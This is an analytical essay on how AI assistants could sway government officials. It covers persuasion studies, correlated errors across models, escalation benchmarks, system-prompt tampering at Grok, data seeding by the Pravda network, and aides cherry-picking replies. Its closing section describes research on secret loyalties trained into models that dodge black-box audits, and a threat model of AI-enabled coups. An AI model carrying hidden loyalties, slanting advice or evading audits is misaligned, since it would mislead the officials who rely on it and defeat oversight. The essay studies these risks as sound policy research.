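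The 48% reduction in the American study may overstate the warning's effect, because it averages the percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction in points was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which people moved without a warning. Still, the warning took seconds to read and did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues' result is less conclusive than their title suggests. Their estimates are consistent with a warning reducing users' belief that they were right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the whole effect in the 2023 drafting experiment.

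Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot is openly arguing a case than when it is helping to write or taking the user's side. People already have a reason to resist an argument against their own view, and a warning gives them another, but they may see nothing to resist in a helpful suggestion or a compliment. Officials mostly use assistants for help with their own work, so the cases where warnings failed are probably the better guide to what a warning on a government assistant would achieve.

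### From paid participants to officials

Most of these assistants had hidden instructions to take a side, while a department's assistant normally has none, so the experimental effects are almost certainly larger than those of everyday use. The everyday effect is probably not zero, though. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) announced a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. According to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the facts were accurate. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the summaries that search engines show above their results. Ordinary assistants also supply a lot of information quickly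 by default, which was the most effective method in the persuasion experiments.

Officials usually know more about their subjects than people recruited online, which should make them harder to persuade. The evidence for this is moderate. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. People with firm opinions also seem harder to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. But officials often turn to an assistant because they don't know a subject, as Kyle did with antimatter and Tuberville with Medicaid.

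Politicians may also resist evidence for the wrong reasons. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret and found that their existing attitudes distorted their reading of it. More evidence made the distortion worse. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that a chatbot presenting many facts would have more trouble changing the mind of a committed minister than that of a study volunteer. The same chatbot might easily give the minister more reasons to go ahead with a policy he or she already favours.

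Higher stakes should make officials more careful than experiment participants, who lose nothing if they misjudge covenant marriage. Nobody has tested how much this protects officials, and they also have less time. In the drafting experiment, the assistant's effect on the text was about half as large among people who took four to six minutes as among the fastest writers. The experiment did not assign writing times at random, so this is only weak evidence that slowing down helps.

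Even a small shift in judgement can matter if it affects many decisions. Suppose 100 officials each consider a similar proposal, their support is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 approves it. An assistant that raises everyone's support by three points changes three of the 100 decisions. No official would seem to have lost their independence, but all three decisions would change from rejection to approval. Weak effects therefore do not by themselves refute the concentrated-channel argument.

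Staff who object are probably the strongest protection that officials have and participants in the persuasion experiments lacked. A colleague can point out what the chatbot left out, and can talk to the minister for longer than a quarter of an hour. The participants talked to strangers, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. An adviser can also prepare a long paper in advance, which removes much of the AI's advantage in speed. But the experiments did not include such a colleague, so we can only guess how much protection one provides. A colleague provides none if the minister uses the assistant directly and tells nobody, and less if the colleague has consulted the same assistant.

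Repeated use could push in either direction. A participant usually talked to a chatbot once, whereas Wildberger described an hour or two a day. With experience, an official may learn where an assistant is unreliable, although a bad piece of policy advice may take years to show. If the assistant has a steady slant, its effects could also accumulate. Suppose each conversation moves someone by s points, and a fraction r of the existing shift survives until the next one. The total then approaches

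s + sr + sr² + … = s / (1 − r)

If 40% of a shift in opinion lasts a month, as it roughly did with GPT-4o, the total effect of monthly conversations on the same issue would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. With weekly conversations, about 81% of the shift would last until the next one, and the total would reach about five times the single effect. That is probably too high, because opinions can only shift so far and people get tired of hearing the same case. The calculation also assumes a constant slant, while an assistant's answers vary with the question and the version of the model. But it shows why an experiment with a single conversation could understate the effect of months of daily use.

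## Shared leanings and shared errors across models

An assistant may have leanings from its training, even without hidden instructions to take a side. An official who suspects this can ask a second assistant the same question, but this helps only if the second one doesn't share the first one's leanings or mistakes.

### Fifteen Romanian laws

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models a task close to a legislative aide's. They asked each model to write the most likely official explanation for each of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law, on subjects such as employment and crime. With five attempts per proposal, the models produced 450 texts. An AI judge then scored each text from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real explanatory memorandum.

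Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged 4.63 or 4.64 for overall closeness, while three Llama models from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did best on proposals that followed a familiar template. Proposals to implement European Union directives or change procedures averaged 4.53, compared with 3.93 for a plan to earmark money for a particular religious institution. On unusual proposals like that one, the models tended to give plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones. Haiku scored higher for covering the official arguments (4.45) than for factual accuracy (4.09), and its errors included invented article numbers.

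A model can score highly without giving good advice, because an explanatory memorandum makes the case for a law. A model that reproduces it perfectly would be useful to the sponsor, but a legislator deciding how to vote also needs the objections. The scores were probably also generous. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer texts, and the three top models wrote roughly twice as much as the others.

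Lucau and Voicu didn't score the texts for ideology, so their results can't show whether ignorance of local politics is, as they conclude, a bigger risk for legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their finding that strong and weak models mostly had trouble with the same proposals is more useful to anyone seeking a second opinion. An aide who doubted one model's account of the religious funding could easily get an equally poor account from another.

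### Advice in a foreign-policy crisis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test models on foreign policy (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers turned these into 66,473 multiple-choice questions by inserting different countries. They calculated how often each model chose each kind of response within a scenario, then averaged across scenarios so that those with many versions would not dominate the results.

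Each of the seven models tested, all from 2024, recommended cooperation to the five main countries (the United States, Britain, China, India and Russia) more than 75% of the time. The models differed significantly only on escalation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to avoid it, while the smaller of two Llama models and Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended force most often.

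The models' advice also depended on the options they were given. In one scenario, a country that has declared a border treaty void must either accept that the treaty settles the matter or send troops to occupy the disputed area. With only two options in each scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models. When a threat of force was added as a third option, Gemini usually chose it. In the intervention scenarios, too, every model chose the most extreme response less often when there was a middle one. An official who writes the options before consulting an assistant may therefore determine much of the answer, as Eustice accused civil servants of doing with ministers.

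The benchmark can't show that a model is too aggressive, because the scenarios have no correct answers and CSIS did not give them to diplomats for comparison. Choosing force in 45% of cases might be reckless, or close to what a foreign ministry's staff would choose from the same short list. All the questions were in English, and developers have since replaced all seven models.

### Chinese and Western models

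CSIS later added a second Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. All eight models, including the Chinese ones, gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. In the two-option scenarios, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama more than half the time advised the United States and Britain to use force. None of the original seven models did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when Jensen and colleagues counted only the scenarios that all five main countries shared.

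The cause may be the training text, which presumably contains a great deal about American and British military interventions. The pattern doesn't clearly favour either side, since a country that follows advice to escalate may regret it. But if Washington and London both consulted these models in a crisis, the models could push both governments towards force, and each could mistake the other's agreement for independent confirmation.

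CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before the two presidents' May 2026 summit, warns about Chinese models in particular. The results on conventional conflict only partly support this. Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, but the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory, followed by DeepSeek. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found DeepSeek significantly more escalatory than GPT-4o and Claude but similar to Gemini and the smaller Llama, and DeepSeek did not stand out on intervention, cooperation or alliances. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, sorted the eight models into the same two groups. The larger Llama escalated about as often as Claude, so even knowing a model's developer did not reliably predict how escalatory it was.

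A follow-up study of nuclear decisions found a clearer national difference among seven American and Chinese models. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen most often chose to threaten their use, at around 20%, and recommended acquiring them significantly more often than models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. When CSIS described these results, the team had submitted the study to a conference but had not yet published it. The study also covered only two Chinese developers, which is too few to say much about Chinese models in general.

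### Why political questionnaires predict advice poorly

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and measures economic and social views separately. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times, each time in a new conversation, and usually used the most frequent answer.

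The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left, as in earlier research. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since a previous test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes gave such different results for the same chatbot that neither is likely to predict its advice on a question such as pension reform.

Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, leaned left on both quizzes. But the only sources it cited were a handful of conservative outlets, often for articles that had little to do with the question. Someone using it for a research note would probably be influenced more by those sources than by the views the quizzes measured. Refusals to answer are equally uninformative, because a model that won't rate a statement about abortion may still choose which arguments about abortion to put in a briefing.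 A new version can also change a result quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered the quizzes, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often.

A moderate overall score can also hide strong leanings on particular subjects. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models to act as a member of Congress voting on bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding cases and a voter answering a survey, then compared their answers with those of real legislators, justices and voters. As legislators, the models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale, but on a second scale, related to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. As voters, the models were closer to Democrats overall.

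These averages often combined very liberal answers on some subjects with very conservative ones on others. If a model is moderate on average only because its answers on immigration and gun control offset each other, that moderation doesn't help an official working on immigration. Versions of the same model also differed. Llama 3.2 1B sided more often with the Supreme Court's conservatives, while other versions of Llama sided more often with its liberals.

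The wording around a question can affect a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Michele Loi, who ran the experiments for AlgorithmWatch, has published more about how they worked. In 26 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the strength of a short political argument, then usually rated the identical text again under a series of supposed authors. In eight of the runs, the ratings did not change. Because the repeated ratings took place in the same conversation, the model could have been reacting to its own earlier ratings. This weakens AlgorithmWatch's example of an argument for nuclear power whose rating changed with its supposed source.

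*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) also summarises a larger study that fixed this problem by making a separate request for each of 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.72 and 0.74 with the same attributions, so the low rating seems to have come from the mismatch between CODEPINK and the national-security argument rather than from a general bias against the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 showed similar effects on German and Swiss topics, while the older GPT-4o showed only small ones. If a ministry used such a model to rate consultation responses, a charity's response could be rated lower because it agreed with industry.

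This sensitivity to sources can also produce a national leaning. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* examined how four models' ratings of texts changed with the supposed author. In its 2025 results, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed less with texts on Taiwan's sovereignty when told that a Chinese model had written them. Loi cites a starker example from this line of research, in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". A general political quiz would probably miss this leaning, because it appears only with certain combinations of subject and author.

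Lucau and Voicu cite research in which the political orientation of ChatGPT and Gemini changed with the language of the question. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models' choices between Chilean policy proposals with people's choices. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random guessing, and each proposal's popularity alone predicted people's choices better than the models did. A good result on an American quiz is therefore weak evidence about a model's advice in Chile or Romania.

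None of these tests used prompts that officials wrote. AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts of Germany's chancellor and research minister as well as Wildberger's. The research ministry gave much the same answer as Wildberger's ministry, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings. Until governments release more prompts, researchers can show that wording, language and model version can change an answer, but not how often they change the answers ministers get.

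### Why five opinions can be worth little more than one

Shared mistakes can mislead a government even when nobody has tried to influence the models. If five advisers each estimate the cost of a new benefit and their errors are independent, one adviser's overestimate will often offset another's underestimate, and the average will be better than a typical single estimate. But averaging removes much less of the error if all five rely on the same faulty figure.

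The correlation r measures how closely two advisers' errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. If each of n advisers has the same error variance σ², and each pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first term in the square brackets adds up the advisers' separate variances, and the second adds the overlap between each adviser and the others. With five advisers, the variance of the average is 0.20 of one adviser's if r = 0, but (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 if r = 0.6. If a single estimate is typically wrong by £100 million, the average of five would typically be wrong by about £45 million with r = 0 and £82 million with r = 0.6.

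Asking more advisers hardly helps when their errors are strongly correlated. At r = 0.6, even a thousand advisers would not reduce the variance of their average below 0.60. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the advisers always underestimate costs by £50 million, so does their average, however many there are.

A similar problem affects yes-or-no questions. If each of five independent advisers is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

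10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the advisers are right. Five copies of one source always give the same answer, so their majority is right only 80% of the time. Unanimity is even more misleading, because five independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 3,125 questions, while five copies would all be wrong once in five. A minister who mistakes the copies for independent advisers will feel surest when all five agree, even though their agreement adds no evidence beyond one copy's answer.

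Answers from different assistants are independent only to the extent that their models make different mistakes. The number of suppliers doesn't measure this, because several products can run on the same model.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. One set of results covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% expected from random choice.

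Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old assistant with the best models from two rival companies could therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer would attract people too, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are right will appear to share an error. The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula.

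The same researchers got a closer estimate of r from a test in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. They subtracted a human's rating from each model's and correlated the differences. For models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. With that value in the formula, the average of five models' ratings has 0.72 times the error variance of one model's rating. But the true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in the human's rating appears as an error in every model's.

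The researchers then simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, that share would have been about 0.3%. Similarly, if every department uses a model to shorten its list of proposals, a workable policy option that the models tend to undervalue might be dropped from every list.

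Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their mistakes as correct when it would make the same ones. A department that has one model check another's work should therefore expect the checker to miss some mistakes that both models make. This applies to the AI judge in the Romanian study, although it based its marks on a comparison with the official text, which would have exposed at least some shared mistakes.

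Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, provide evidence that bears more directly on summaries. They took 120 web documents in which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes and asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences by importance. When each choice consisted of 14 sentences from a typical document of 70, two readers had about 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of the overlap came from a shared preference for sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. The readers shared 0.6 more sentences than this preference alone would produce, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

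That pair agreed unusually closely, but even the median pair of models from different companies agreed about 2.2 times as much as two readers did. The smallest models agreed about as much as the readers. Models from different countries agreed slightly more than those from the same country, so a European ministry that compares an American summary with a Chinese one may not get a more varied selection. Two models from 2026 also agreed much more than two from 2024 did.

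The comparison with readers is not quite fair, because the models all had the same instruction and the readers had none. The models' lists also contained only their top choices, while the researchers drew at random from everything a reader had highlighted. Treating the models' choices the same way halved the gap in agreement between the readers and the two models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, but the two models still agreed with each other about three times as much as the readers did. Asking a second assistant to summarise a consultation therefore looks like a weak way to find what the first one left out.

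Similarity in open-ended answers is harder to establish. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the study had no human answers for comparison. It mostly compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which would make almost any group of writers look alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original study's threshold for similarity.

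Some similarity remained after this correction. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of which compared it to a river. But prompts that asked for more variety reliably produced more varied answers. An official who wants varied options should therefore ask one assistant for several before assuming that another company's product will supply them.

The causes of this similarity are uncertain, partly because developers keep their training data secret. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that many models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and that developers use similar designs and alignment methods. *Artificial Hivemind* adds that some models may have been trained on text written by other models. None of these causes requires companies to coordinate, and a government can't remove them by contracting with another developer.

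### Whether human advisers are more independent

Ministries' human advisers are not independent either. Officials in one country often attend the same universities, read the same newspapers and use the same official forecasts. They may also share an incentive not to contradict the minister. AlgorithmWatch accepts that bias and unclear influences on decisions existed in government long before chatbots. If officials' errors already have a correlation of 0.6, giving them all the same assistant may not make much difference.

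Nobody has measured that correlation for officials in a way that allows a direct comparison with models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's readers are a poor substitute because they were strangers marking whatever interested them. Officials work from common instructions and often have similar training, so they would probably agree with each other more. The CSIS and Romanian tests don't provide the comparison either, because neither had human advisers do the same task as the models.

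A fair comparison would use questions whose answers will become known within a year, such as how many people will claim a new benefit or what a rail project will have cost by December. Officials from several departments would answer alone. The organisers would randomly assign some to work without an assistant, some to use the same assistant and some to use assistants built on different developers' models. They would also collect answers directly from the models. Once the results were known, they could calculate how large each group's errors were and how strongly those errors were correlated.

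A shared assistant could make officials' errors more alike and still improve the advice, so both the error variance and the correlation matter. Suppose that, without an assistant, each official's estimate has an error variance of 1 and the correlation between officials' errors is 0.3. The average of five estimates then has an error variance of 0.44. If the assistant halves each official's variance but raises the correlation to 0.7, the variance of the average falls to 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. If the correlation rises to 0.9 instead, the variance of the average is 0.46, slightly worse than without the assistant, even though each official's own estimate has improved.

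For questions about values, which have no correct answer, the organisers could count how many distinct workable options each group proposed. They should also include officials from several countries. The reply that officials share habits too is strongest within a single ministry. It is weaker between, say, Paris and Seoul, where officials have different training and read different newspapers. A model used in both capitals could lead both governments to the same wrong forecast, which one of them might otherwise have disputed.

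## Who could influence the answers officials receive

Models can share a leaning or a mistake without anybody intending it, but an assistant's answers could also be changed on purpose, which is the fourth condition of the concentrated-channel argument. Those who could change them include the companies that make the models, the governments that buy them, outsiders who publish text for models to find, and the aides or visitors who type the questions.

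### Developers and owners

A developer can change a model's answers by retraining it, which is slow and usually takes many people, or by editing its system prompt, which one person can do in minutes. Most of what outsiders know about such changes comes from the case of Grok.

In early 2025 somebody edited Grok's prompt to stop it naming Elon Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation, according to a July 2026 opinion article in The New Republic. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, and for a few hours it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

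xAI said that the May change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also called the February change unauthorised, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

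Publishing the prompts did not prevent a worse episode in July. xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and Grok later praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed the instruction. The company later apologised and blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours and had made Grok too likely to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones.

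xAI attributed the May incident to someone breaking its rules and the July incident to an approved update that went wrong. The July explanation is less reassuring for a government customer, because stricter review can stop a rogue employee but may not catch a change that the reviewers want. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If so, even a developer who wants only a small change can't be sure how much an instruction will alter the answers.

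Musk has also openly changed one of Grok's answers. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this idiotic and promised to "fix in the morning". The next day a new version gave low fertility as the biggest threat. The question has no correct answer, but a minister who asked it on both days would have received different answers because Grok's owner disliked the first. Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved to the right between May and July.

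The May change applied to the bot on X. It would not have affected a department that rented the model and wrote its own prompt, though a change in training probably would have. Anyone on X could see the bot's replies, so thousands of people could compare them within hours. An official's conversation with an assistant is private, so a department may take much longer to realise that several people have received similarly odd answers.

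### Governments as customers

A government that buys assistants can tell suppliers what kind of answers it wants. *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give truthful answers to factual questions, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

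In its order, published in the Federal Register (2025), the administration argues that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to the public but has a duty to buy accurate tools for its own use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, and another that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

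These examples are weak evidence of how a model would brief a minister on pensions, but the concern behind them is reasonable. In a study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' political answers, and even the Democrats perceived nearly every major model as leaning left. A civil service is meant to work for whichever party wins, and its assistant should too. The second principle is also narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, because its rule for developers targets deliberate slant that users can't see.

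*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. OMB requires them to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. Suppliers must provide their rules on acceptable use, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the content filters and the results of bias tests, but doesn't have to, so it can meet the minimum without seeing the instructions most likely to contain a hidden slant. OMB exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

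Critics object that whoever defines neutrality can use the definition to push their own politics on suppliers. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and Brookings notes that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. Trump described the target as "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that wants federal contracts can't know in advance which answer about, say, racial gaps in policing will count as dogma, so it may be safest to change every answer that might annoy the administration.

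The pressure extends beyond procurement. In the month the order was issued, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed that steering chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deception. The order had advised hesitation about regulating models sold to the public, but the FTC showed much less of it in its proposal. The New Republic points out that the proposal mentions xAI only once, in a footnote that quotes an advertisement describing Grok as "truth-seeking".

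Grok is also the main evidence that the administration applies its rules unevenly. Merve Hickok heads a policy group that, with others, told OMB that Grok's record violated the order. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Hickok complains that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok. She also objects that the guidance lets suppliers assess themselves and sends many complaints about bias to the supplier instead of the government.

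Evidence that the pressure has changed answers is weaker. The New Republic claims that companies are over-complying. Its best example is Meta, which advertised in April 2025 that its new Llama models had a political lean comparable to Grok's, but that was three months before the order. Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes and found no sign that mainstream ones other than Grok had moved right to suit Washington. It ran the quizzes before OMB's guidance, so they can't show what suppliers have done since.

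Later drafts of the rules for suppliers show how much the government's demands can shift. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contract clause proposed in March, would have barred assistants from refusing requests because of their suppliers' own policies. GSA dropped that ban in June but tightened the neutrality rule. Suppliers would have had to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts to comply, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

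The final version, in effect since 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Suppliers need only make "reasonable efforts" to keep factual answers accurate and objective. However, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The final version therefore requires less of suppliers but gives them less protection against an official who simply dislikes their answers. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

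American pressure could also reach officials in other countries. If a developer retrains its general model to satisfy Washington, instead of making a separate version for the American government, a ministry in London or Seoul that uses the model will get the altered answers. The GSA clause requires suppliers to disclose changes made at a foreign government's request, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A ministry abroad that is worried about American influence could reasonably ask its suppliers to disclose changes made at Washington's request.

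### Text written for models to find

Outsiders can publish text that an assistant may retrieve when it searches the web or that a developer may use in training, though they can't edit a system prompt. Retrieved text can affect answers within days, but only until the page disappears from search results. Training text takes longer to have an effect, and its influence is much harder to remove.

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots' answers is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, which led researchers to suspect that the stories were intended for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time.

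Alyukov and colleagues reported a much less alarming result later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mostly when reliable sources have written little about a subject, not because Russia has successfully trained them to prefer it.

The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's included leading ones and requests to write up the false claim, so 33% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The explanation about missing sources should only partly reassure officials. A question about a famous event in the war in Ukraine will bring up plenty of good journalism, but a desk officer may need to know about a minor border incident or an obscure company that the network has covered more than anyone else.

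Political parties have a more ordinary reason to write for chatbots, which is to win votes. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, an article on a Polish news site, describes a study in which researchers at the Open University of Catalonia asked chatbots more than 1,200 questions, such as whom to vote for if worried about unemployment. Every chatbot recommended Spain's governing Socialist party, PSOE, most often, in every language tested. The article attributes this to the party's websites, which had more question-and-answer sections and tables than its rivals' did. That is plausible, but many models lean left, which could also explain the result. A better test would be to change one party's website and ask the questions again.

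The same article says that Reform UK appeared in 88% of Google's AI summaries because its supporters had posted so many comments online. Reform was also the biggest winner of that year's local elections, so it would have appeared often anyway, and a summary can mention a party without favouring it. But companies already sell services that promise clients more visibility in chatbots' answers, and a trade association could use them before a minister reviews its industry.

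An assistant that searches only a department's own files is less exposed to the open web, but those files include documents sent in by outsiders. A lobby group can write its consultation response to suit the software that will summarise it, much as it would once have written the first page to hold a busy official's attention. Someone who checks the sources behind the summary may notice this. Influence through web pages has an unusually wide reach, because one set of pages can affect assistants from several competing developers at once.

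### Aides and visitors

The person typing the questions can influence the answers without any technical access. An aide can choose the assistant, upload some documents and leave out others, and phrase the question to make one answer more likely. A visitor can do the same with his own AI tool, as Musk reportedly did when Trump questioned Grok in the Oval Office.

An aide can also ask several times and print only the best reply. Suppose an assistant supports the aide's preferred option in 30% of its answers. If the aide asks five times and the answers vary independently, the chance of at least one favourable answer is

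1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%

The minister sees one confidently written page and does not know that the assistant would usually have given a different answer. Before chatbots, an aide who wanted to sway the minister would have had to find a willing expert or make the argument openly.

An aide's influence usually reaches one leader, so it doesn't depend on a few companies serving everyone. It may be the most likely kind, because the aide knows what the leader is about to decide, which a distant developer normally doesn't. The leader can easily check for it by asking the assistant the question again in different words, ideally without the aide in the room.

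### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a more extreme danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it served one person's interests while appearing to work normally for everyone else. They are mainly concerned with future systems, more capable than people, that a small group could use to seize power. They add that a chief executive with sole control of the most advanced systems could use them to hide such loyalties.

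An AI adviser with a secret loyalty would be a milder case. It might give excellent advice on schools and hospitals for years, and slant its advice only when a minister considered a rule that would hurt the party it served.

The argument rests on several assumptions. Somebody with access to training must be willing to install the loyalty, and their colleagues must either miss it or keep quiet. The loyalty must survive later training and the tests that developers and customers run. Because nobody can list years ahead which questions will matter to the beneficiary, the model must be able to identify them and slant its answers to them without being detected. People with power must also rely on the model.

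The assumption about tests has the strongest experimental support. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a concealed loyalty to a politician. Auditors who could examine only the models' answers mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found some of the planted material. The behaviour was crude, since the models encouraged extreme acts, and it did not appear reliably in unfamiliar conversations. Nobody has shown that a model can keep slanting its answers subtly and selectively enough to fool a cabinet.

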